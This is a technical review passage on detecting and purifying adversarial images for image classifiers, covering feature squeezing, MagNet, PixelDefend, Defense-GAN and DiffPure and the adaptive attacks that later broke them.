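The framework has guarantees about how much of the normal data can be corrupted before the estimates break down. But an adaptive attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the input until its distance looks normal. The guarantees don't rule out such inputs, though a more accurate covariance matrix could make them harder to find.

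Other researchers now use the original score mainly as a baseline for attack detection, as *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) does. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested medical images on three types of network. The Mahalanobis detector was less accurate and raised more false alarms than a test that adds random noise and checks whether the prediction changes. The Mahalanobis detector did well against typical attacks by someone with full access to the classifier, but the paper describes it as vulnerable to attackers who adapt to the features it measures.

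## Comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

The density, dimensionality and Mahalanobis scores are computed from the unmodified image. A detector can also alter the image slightly, classify it again and check whether the prediction changes. Some detectors add random noise. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) simplifies the image instead. They reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to hide their changes. For example, people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white, so most of the 256 shades of grey in an MNIST image are unnecessary.

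### Rounding colours and smoothing pixels

Xu and colleagues call each simplification a squeezer. Colour-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ levels, and a value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$v' = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^b - 1)\, v\big)}{2^b - 1}$$

Reducing an image to one bit per pixel turns values below 0.5 black and the rest white. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, such as a 2 × 2 block. Non-local smoothing searches a wider area for similar patches and averages them, which reduces noise but keeps edges sharp.

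Rounding works against small changes to many pixels. If an attacker raises every black pixel of a digit to 0.3, one-bit rounding turns them all black again. But if the attacker turns a few black pixels fully white, rounding leaves them white. Median smoothing works better against such large changes to a few pixels. In a 3 × 3 block where every pixel is 0.2, changing one pixel to 1 leaves the median at 0.2, whereas the average would rise to 0.29. But if the attacker raises all nine pixels by 0.03, the median rises by 0.03 too.

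Rounding is less effective on photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range. Rounding to four bits leaves 16 levels, about 0.067 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker raises a pixel by 0.008, its rounded value usually stays the same, but about 12% of the time the pixel crosses a rounding boundary and its rounded value jumps by 0.067. The average change is therefore still about 0.008. Rounding redistributes the attack more than it removes it, although this can be enough to disrupt a carefully optimised pattern.

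### The largest gap between predictions

The detector classifies the original image and each simplified version, and measures how far apart the predictions are. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for an image $x$, and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the squeezers, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_j \lVert p(x) - p(q_j(x)) \rVert_1$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, so the score lies between 0 and 2. The table shows an invented example with three classes.

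| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Horse | L1 gap from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Fewer colours | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Median-smoothed | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.60 |

The larger gap is 1.60, so that is the image's score. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, and the detector would flag this image.

Xu and colleagues chose the largest gap because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and one effective squeezer is enough to expose an adversarial image. But the squeezer that changes the prediction most also determines a normal image's score, which can cause false alarms. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of normal training images exceeded it. This step needs no adversarial examples, but they used attacks to decide which squeezers to combine.

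### Accuracy on simplified images

A squeezer is useful for detection if it restores the right answer on adversarial images and rarely changes predictions on normal ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with up to eleven static attacks per dataset, each applied to 100 images the classifier had labelled correctly. The table shows the classifier's accuracy. The L-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack makes small changes to many pixels, and the L0 version makes large changes to a few.

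| Dataset and squeezer | All attacks | Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner, L0 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 13% | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 63% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, 2 × 2 median | 48% | 70% | 39% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 2% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 45% | 69% | 7% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 77% | 84% | 88% | 89.3% |
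| CIFAR-10, non-local smoothing | 53% | 80% | 11% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, none | 3% | 0% | 0% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 52% | 66% | 38% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 68% | 75% | 85% | 65.4% |

On MNIST, one-bit rounding barely lowers accuracy on clean images. It corrects every image in the table from the L-infinity attacks and none from the L0 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the median filter restores most of the accuracy lost to the attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images by about five and a half percentage points.

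Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a squeezer alone, because it gives attackers a new target. An image made only of the values 0.49 and 0.51 looks plain grey, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture. Comparing the predictions would expose this trick, because the classifier responds very differently to the grey image and the rounded one.

### Detection rates

The table shows the best combination of squeezers for each dataset. The detection rates cover only adversarial images that fooled the classifier.

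| Dataset | Squeezers | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, 2 × 2 median | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

The detector also flagged 20–25% of the adversarial images that had failed to fool the classifier. An operator could use these alarms to notice an attacker before an attack succeeds.

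On CIFAR-10, the combined squeezers caught at least 98% of images from every version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 21% from the fast gradient sign method and 55% from its iterative version. The fast gradient sign method is usually the easiest attack to detect. Xu and colleagues suspected that these simpler attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can undo.

The high threshold on CIFAR-10 also limits what the detector can catch. If smoothing turns a prediction of 75% cat and 25% dog into the reverse, the top label changes but the gap is only 1.0, so the image passes. A lower threshold would flag too many normal photographs, since simplification changes their predictions too. To compare their detector with another one, Xu and colleagues reduced the false positive rate to 0.4% on MNIST and 1.3% on CIFAR-10, and the detection rates fell to 79% and 62%.

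Detection also depends on the quality of the classifier. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), the median filter alone detected 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, but with a false positive rate of 20%. The classifier was only 78% accurate, and the researchers attributed the false positives to its unstable predictions on ordinary photographs.

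### An attacker who accounts for the squeezers

He and colleagues, who also evaded a combination of three unrelated detectors, attacked an early version of feature squeezing that used colour reduction and a 2 × 2 median filter. They started with up to 100 test images from each dataset, excluding any the classifier already got wrong. To evade the full detector, an altered image had to be misclassified and score below 0.3076, the threshold that worked best on MNIST. The attack succeeded on every image. The table shows the average L2 distortion.

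| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter was the best squeezer on CIFAR-10 against static attacks, but it gave no protection on that dataset once the attacker took it into account. On MNIST, a larger 5 × 5 median filter even made the attack easier, with a distortion of 0.612.

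A distortion of 0.601, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than three steps on the 256-level scale. The attacked images scored 0.168 on average, compared with 0.225 for the originals. No threshold would work, because one low enough to catch the typical attacked image would also reject many of the originals.

Colour reduction alone required more distortion on CIFAR-10 than the full detector, which seems odd because the detector includes colour reduction. An image that fools the classifier and passes the detector with such a low score will usually also fool the classifier after colour reduction, so the 0.945 figure probably reflects a poor search and overstates the strength of colour reduction. He and colleagues could not use gradients through the rounding step, so they searched repeatedly from random starting points.

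### The designers' reply

Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on their final MNIST detector, which had a different classifier and a much stricter threshold of 0.0029. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong digit counted, 44% when the target was the next digit, and 24% when the target was the digit with the lowest predicted probability. Many of the resulting images looked obviously altered. When the researchers clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate was 1% for the untargeted attack and zero for the targeted ones.

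They also proposed randomizing the rounding cutoff, so that an attacker would not know in advance which pixels would turn black. In their experiment, the cutoff followed a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. They then tested this defense against an attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The table shows the success rates with no limit on distortion.

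| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong digit | 68% | 17% | 47% |
| The next digit | 44% | 16% | 35% |
| The least likely digit | 24% | 8% | 29% |

These results are better evidence of the attack's weakness than of the detector's strength. With no limit on distortion, an attacker could replace the image with a genuine picture of the target digit, which would pass the detector about 96% of the time. The attack succeeded only 24% of the time, so its search failed to find successful images that certainly exist. The result at 0.3 has a similar weakness, because it came from clipping the changes made by an attack designed for L2 distortion, not from searching for the best attack within that limit.

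Xu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on colour photographs because they lacked a suitable implementation of the non-local filter. They acknowledged that robustness against adaptive attackers needed more study, but argued that their detector makes the attacker's task much harder. The adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per digit, about 60 times as long as the ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues later rejected this kind of argument in general, because a slower attack does not make a defence more robust.

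Even an attacker who ignores the detector can sometimes get past it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) strengthened two existing attacks by raising the confidence required of the elastic-net attack and the distortion allowed to the iterative fast gradient sign method. Images from both attacks evaded the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with minimal visible distortion. The further an image lies past the class boundary, the less likely a mild simplification is to move it back across. High-confidence images had also evaded detection by local intrinsic dimensionality.

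### Correcting the answer instead of raising an alarm

If simplifying an image often restores the right label, a system could use the new label. Li and Li tried this on adversarial ImageNet photographs with a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the classifier's top five. By that measure, accuracy rose from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the original photographs. A 5 × 5 filter did worse, at 68.0%. Li and Li called the experiment "overly simplistic" and presented it mainly as a sign that neural networks rely too much on fine local detail.

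Carlini and Wagner found that the 3 × 3 blur corrected 80% of images from their standard attack on MNIST. An attacker unaware of the blur could still succeed by tripling the distortion. If the attacker knew about the blur, the standard attack worked unchanged on the combined system with no extra distortion, because averaging each block is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer to the network.

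Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, looked for transformations that would be harder to attack in this way. They tested five on ImageNet:

- Cropping takes 30 random crops of the image, enlarges each one and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds colours to three bits.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice.
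- Total variation minimisation drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches, taken from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs.

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. If $m$ is 1 for the pixels that the method keeps and 0 for the others, the rebuilt image is the $z$ that minimises

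$$\lVert m \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps $z$ close to the input at the selected pixels, and the second penalises fine variation, including the faint patterns that attacks add. Quilting goes further, since the finished image contains no pixel that the attacker has touched. The attacker can still influence which patches appear, however, because the algorithm matches them to the altered image.

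The network labelled 76% of clean photographs correctly. On attacked photographs, random crops restored accuracy to 40–60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting to 30–40%. Retraining the network on transformed images helped much more. Quilting then defended against 80–90% of attacks, but these targeted the original network, not the retrained one.

In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained network but did not know that the system transformed its inputs. The table shows the accuracy, including results for ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against several models.

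| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 66% | 70% | 80% |
| Fast gradient sign | 50% | 31% | 40% | 69% |
| Iterative fast gradient sign | 44% | 41% | 33% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 45% | 45% | 35% | 2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41% | 48% | 31% | 22% |

The transformations did far better than ensemble adversarial training against the iterative attacks, but the comparison favours them because the attacks ignored part of their defence. Ensemble adversarial training had no hidden step. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this difference, but expected total variation minimisation and quilting to withstand even an attacker who knew about them. An attacker can't easily compute a gradient through either method, and both involve random choices, so an adversarial image has to work for a range of possible outputs. They left attacks designed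 for these transformations to future work.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues carried out such attacks within months. They introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily causes. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, and they identified three types.

| Type | Cause | Defences |
|---|---|---|
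| Shattered gradients | Steps such as rounding, or numerical errors, make the gradient missing or wrong | Guo's transformations, thermometer encoding, local intrinsic dimensionality |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence makes random choices, so one gradient says little about the next run | Random resizing and padding, randomly switching off hidden units |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long computation makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control | PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which rebuild images with generative models |

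Guo and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting their methods to resist attack, which correspond to shattered and stochastic gradients. Neither effect prevents adversarial images from existing. A transformation that keeps a photograph recognisable must return something close to its input, so an attacker can estimate the gradient as if the transformation changed nothing. The estimate is imperfect but good enough over many steps. Randomness makes any single gradient unreliable, but the average gradient over many random choices still points in a useful direction.

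Athalye and colleagues tested Guo's transformations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They first reproduced the original result, in which the strongest versions kept more than 60% accuracy at a distortion of about 1% of the image's L2 norm, the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered. At the same distortion, Athalye's new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen class every time.

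The defence that randomly resizes and pads the image failed in the same way. Its designers' strongest attack had left it 32.8% accurate, and they had dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". The new attack reduced the accuracy to zero without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031.

Thermometer encoding resembles colour reduction. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, at a distortion of 0.031, a network using the encoding had 50% accuracy against the attack used by the encoding's designers, but 0% against the new attack. When the network was also trained on adversarial examples, these figures were 80% and 30%. The same training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the system weaker. The designers had trained the network against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding,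 and the network had not learned to resist a better one.

Guo's results now show protection only against attackers who don't know about the transformation. Athalye and colleagues added that the defence might also be stronger against someone who lacks full details of the quilting process. An operator could try to keep the patch library secret, but Athalye's experiments did not measure how much this would help.

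Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of masked gradients became a common check for new defences. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found that researchers had begun to treat a defence without these signs as safe. They showed that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had said that their list might be incomplete.

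### Squeezing and compression in 2025 and 2026

Feature squeezing is still used, mostly as a baseline. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes it as one of the best-established detectors of its kind, but notes that attackers can evade such methods. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) says that detectors based on image transformations are lightweight and work with any model, but are less effective against attacks trained to survive the transformation.

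Baselines with the same name can differ considerably from the original. *Provable Adversarial Detection* uses only the 2 × 2 median filter and sets the threshold for a 20% false positive rate. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how well a model's answers match the correct ones before and after a transformation, which works only in experiments where the correct answers are known.

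In October 2025, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas proposed a more elaborate version of the idea in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*. They use two copies of a classifier. One classifies the original image, and the other, which has had extra training on JPEG2000-compressed images, classifies a compressed version. Compression weakens an attack, so the two copies should disagree more about an adversarial image than about a normal one.

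The detector compares hidden features instead of class probabilities. Before deployment, it builds a statistical profile of each class from the last hidden layer of each of the two networks. To score a new image, it makes several slightly noisy copies and measures how far their features are from every class profile, which gives one list of distances per network. The score is the L2 distance between the two lists, and a high score marks the image as suspicious.

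Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas tested it against the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool, the elastic-net attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, JSMA and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. Detection rates ranged from 97% to 100% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of 50 ImageNet classes. They set each threshold so that every clean image would pass, apparently using the same clean images as in the evaluation. If so, the thresholds guaranteed that there would be no false alarms, and the false-alarm rate on new images was not measured.

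The detection rates include every attacked image, whether or not it fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged all the fast-gradient-sign images, although the ordinary network still labelled 63% of them correctly. The detector therefore responds to the alteration itself. This could help reveal failed attacks, but it could also cause false alarms on harmless changes of similar size. The paper reports no test of this.

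The paper's comparison with feature squeezing is also hard to interpret. It lists a 99.6% detection rate for feature squeezing against the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet, but Xu and colleagues had reported 43% for their best combination.

All seven attacks were static. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas do not report an attack designed to make the two networks give the same wrong answer, although Athalye and colleagues had overcome JPEG compression and other transformations in 2018.

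## Rebuilding the image with a generative model

Rounding colours and smoothing pixels treat every image alike. A generative model learns what normal images look like, so its corrections can be better informed. A defender can use the model to flag inputs that are far from anything it would produce. The defender can also use it for purification, which means replacing an input with a nearby image that the model could plausibly produce and classifying that image instead. Neither use requires examples of attacks, and one model can protect any classifier trained on the same kind of image.

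Both uses assume that attacks push images off the manifold of natural images. Purification also assumes that the nearest plausible image belongs to the right class. That can't always be true, because classifiers mislabel some ordinary photographs. If an attacker finds a plausible image that is close to the original but misclassified, the generative model gives no basis for flagging or changing it.

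### MagNet: autoencoders as detector and repairer

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders to reproduce normal images, much as researchers had done for novelty detection in the 1990s. Their first detector measures the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{ae}(x) \rVert_p$$

where $\mathrm{ae}(x)$ is the autoencoder's output and $p$ is 1 or 2. They set the threshold using normal images only. On MNIST, each detector could reject at most 0.1% of them.

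A slightly altered image may have a small reconstruction error, so on CIFAR-10 they added a second detector. It compares the classifier's predictions for $x$ and $\mathrm{ae}(x)$, as feature squeezing does with a simplified image. For two lists of class probabilities $P$ and $Q$, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

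where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Very confident predictions can hide a difference. With two classes, logits of 20 and 0 give nearly 100% confidence, and so do logits of 10 and 0. The detector therefore divides the logits by 10 or 40 before applying softmax. Dividing by 10 turns the two predictions into 88% and 73%.

An image that passes the detectors goes to the reformer, an autoencoder whose output replaces the image. High-confidence attacks tend to produce images that are far from normal ones, so the detectors catch them. The reformer can repair many of the images that are closer to normal.

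The table shows the share of Carlini–Wagner images that MagNet either flagged or classified correctly. Without MagNet, the classifiers got all of these images wrong.

| Dataset | L2 attack | L-infinity attack | L0 attack | Clean accuracy without MagNet | Clean accuracy with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.8% | 92.0% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 83.0% | 77.5% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

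These attacks were static. When Meng and Chen gave the attacker the reformer's parameters, every attack on it succeeded. They thought an attacker with full knowledge would be very hard to stop, and proposed choosing a reformer at random from a collection so that the attacker would not know which one to fool.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders, and accuracy was about 81%. Images made against one autoencoder nearly always fooled that one, but the classifier labelled about 92.5% of them correctly after any of the other seven. An attacker guessing at random picks the wrong autoencoder seven times in eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is about 81%, which accounts for almost all of the measured accuracy. The test did not include an attacker who tried to fool all eight together.

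Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested roughly that attacker. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, looked for images that got past all of them, and relied on those images also getting past the defender's. The targeted attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.45 changes each color value by about two steps on the 256-level scale.

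Separately trained autoencoders had thus learned corrections similar enough that one attack worked on all of them. Meng and Chen had acknowledged that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

An attacker could evade MagNet even without knowing about it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial images for an undefended network while limiting the L1 distortion, which is the total size of all the pixel changes. These images easily got past MagNet on both datasets.

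Carlini and Wagner also examined APE-GAN, a similar defence whose repair network was trained on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. Their own attack always succeeded. The repair moved the attacked images further from the originals, raising the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8, because the attack had led the network to exaggerate faint marks.

### PixelDefend: searching for a likelier image

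Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested directly whether adversarial images have a low likelihood. They trained a PixelCNN on normal images and ranked each new image $x$ among the $N$ training images $x_i$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_{\text{CNN}}(x_i) \le p_{\text{CNN}}(x)\}}{N + 1}$$

If 499 of 50,000 training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is about 0.01. This is a density threshold expressed as a rank, so the defender can choose the false positive rate directly.

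On CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value clearly lowered the likelihood. The test worked best against the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, and less well against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which make smaller changes. Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the likelihood, although the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly. The p-value therefore responds to pixel noise whether or not the noise misleads the classifier.

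PixelDefend then looks for the most probable image near the input:

$$\max_{x^*}\; p_{\text{CNN}}(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

Solving this exactly would take far too long, so the algorithm works through the image one value at a time:

1. Take the next colour value, going row by row from the top left.
2. Use the values already chosen to compute the probability of each of the 256 possible levels.
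3. Pick the most probable level within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the input's own value.

For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ was 16 steps, so a value of 120 could move to anything from 104 to 136. Setting this limit too small leaves the attack in place, and setting it too large can change what the picture shows. The table gives the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network against attacks of up to 8 steps.

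| Defence | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on iterative attacks | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |
| PixelDefend and training on fast gradient sign | 88% | 68% | 69% | 85% | 84% |

All the other attacks targeted the classifier without PixelDefend. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients vanished over thousands of purification steps, and ten hours of computing produced no image that fooled it. They expected such images to be hard to find, partly because they had trained the generative model separately from the classifier. They promised to release their code and invited others to attack the system.

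Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend within months. They avoided the vanishing gradients by estimating the gradient without backpropagating through the purification steps. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.031, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust. Song and colleagues had found the defense difficult to attack because its gradients were obfuscated. Although they had trained the generative model and the classifier separately, a single image could still mislead both.

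### Why noise lowers the likelihood and house numbers raise it

Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial images lie outside the training distribution, and compared using them to testing a digit classifier on house numbers. A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. Both results are right, because a PixelCNN's likelihood mostly measures how well the model predicts each pixel from its neighbours. Most attacks add small, irregular changes that are hard to predict. House numbers are smoother than typical CIFAR-10 photographs, so their pixels are easier to predict.

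Both effects appear in a simplified model that predicts every pixel value with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$. A value that differs from its prediction by $r$ reduces the log-likelihood by $r^2 / (2\sigma^2)$.

| Image | Average of $r^2$ | Loss per value | Log-likelihood of 3,072 values, relative to a normal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal photograph | $\sigma^2$ | 0.5 nats | 0 |
| Smoother, unfamiliar picture | $\sigma^2/4$ | 0.125 nats | +1,152 nats |
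| Normal photograph with a random change of $\pm\sigma$ to each value | $2\sigma^2$ | 1 nat | −1,536 nats |

(The last row ignores the effect of each change on the predictions for later pixels.)

Song and colleagues had noticed part of this. They wrote in their conclusion that a PixelCNN is sensitive "only in one direction", meaning it detects changes that lower the likelihood more easily than changes that raise it. PixelDefend's p-value is also one-sided, so a smooth, unfamiliar picture would receive a high p-value and appear normal.

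By the same reasoning, an adversarial image can have an ordinary likelihood, because the p-value compares it with the whole training set, not with its own original. A photograph of a plain sky may have such a high likelihood that it still ranks in the middle after being altered. An attacker can also favour changes that are easy to predict. The evidence from PixelDefend therefore concerns the noise that particular attacks leave, and does not show that every adversarial image is improbable.

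### Defense-GAN: the closest image a generator can make

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator $G$ that turns a short random code $z$ into an image, and a second network that tries to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used the generator to restrict what the classifier sees. For an input $x$, the defence searches for the code

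$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

and classifies $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. PixelDefend only moves each pixel within a fixed range, but Defense-GAN discards the input and keeps only the generator's imitation of it. The remaining distance $\lVert G(z^*) - x \rVert_2^2$ also serves as a detection score, and a high value is suspicious.

The search usually took 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting codes. Using more starting codes helped a lot, since a single search often ends at a poor match. More steps helped on clean images, but too many reduced accuracy on attacked ones because the generator began to reproduce the adversarial noise. The score detected large fast-gradient-sign changes well, but detected very small ones poorly at low false positive rates.

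Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, their accuracy was 3–14% without a defence and 92–99% with Defense-GAN. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 63–90%, compared with 75–93% on clean images. The attacker knew the classifier, the generator and even the random starting codes. Samangouei and colleagues argued that the defence would still work, because an attacker would have to follow the gradient back through the entire search.

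Athalye and colleagues saw one of their warning signs of masked gradients in these results, because the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the strongest defended classifier less than 5% of the time even with no limit on distortion. They ran two tests on MNIST.

The first test assumed a perfect search, which would return unchanged any image the generator can produce exactly. The researchers therefore looked for misclassified digits among the generator's own outputs. They found one close to every original, with an average L2 distortion about 46% higher than on an unprotected network. Even with a perfect search, the defence would have 0% accuracy against this attack, because images that a good generator can produce can still be adversarial.

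These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so it returned slightly different images, which the classifier often labelled correctly. A second attack, designed for the imperfect search, reduced accuracy to 55%. The search errors made the defence work better in practice than in theory, so improving the search might weaken it. The 55% is hard to compare with PixelDefend's 9% because it was measured on MNIST, and Defense-GAN had no comparable results on CIFAR-10.

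### One generative model per class

Defense-GAN still relies on an ordinary classifier, which can mislabel what the generator produces. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) replaced that classifier with ten variational autoencoders, one trained on each digit. Their method, which they called analysis by synthesis, searches each model for the code that best explains a new image, estimates the image's likelihood under that model, and chooses the digit whose model gives the highest estimate.

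Comparing the ten likelihoods also works much like taking a likelihood ratio, because a plain background raises all ten by a similar amount, so its effect mostly cancels out.

A simplified version, which chooses the digit whose model can produce the closest image, shows why the method is robust. Suppose the closest 3 is at an L2 distance of 4 from the input and the closest 8 is at a distance of 7. If an attacker alters the input by an L2 distortion of 1, each distance can change by at most 1. The closest 3 is then at most 5 away and the closest 8 at least 6 away, so the answer is still 3. An attacker needs a distortion of at least 1.5 to make the distances equal. An ordinary network has no comparable limit, because a small change in the pixels can change its logits a lot.

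Schott and colleagues derived a bound of this kind and tested the system with many attacks, including some designed to defeat it. They reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time across the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Most successful attacks had to push the digit towards a shape that people would also find ambiguous.

The method requires the models of different classes to be far apart compared with the size of the attacker's changes. Handwritten digits suit it well, but photographs of cats vary in pose, background and lighting, and these differences can easily be larger than those between a cat and a dog. The search must also run once for every class, which would take a lot of computation for ImageNet's thousand classes.

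### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models offered a way to purify photographs without searching for a matching code. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the input $x_a$ with random noise:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\; \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ increases. A diffusion model trained on clean images then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

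Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.9. An attack of 8/255 on the usual scale changes each value by 0.063, and the mixing shrinks this to 0.06. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, more than five times as much, so it hides the attack in individual pixels but leaves the broad shapes recognisable.

Nie and colleagues gave two theoretical reasons to expect this to work. One is a proof that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. The same is true of any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. Enough noise therefore removes the animal as well as the attack, and the proof does not show that the attack disappears first.

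Their second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can be from the clean original $x$. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat x - x \rVert \le \lVert \epsilon_a \rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\; C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. The last two terms show why too much noise is harmful. But the bound is never smaller than the attack itself, so it does not show that purification removes any of it. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\alpha$ at 0.9, the middle term alone is about 26, while the attack in the example has an L2 size of 3.5. The case for DiffPure therefore rests on experiments.

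The DiffPure experiments covered CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality pictures of faces. The main test was AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. DiffPure was up to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.7 points more accurate on ImageNet. Its lead was up to 36 points against types of attack that those networks had not seen in training.

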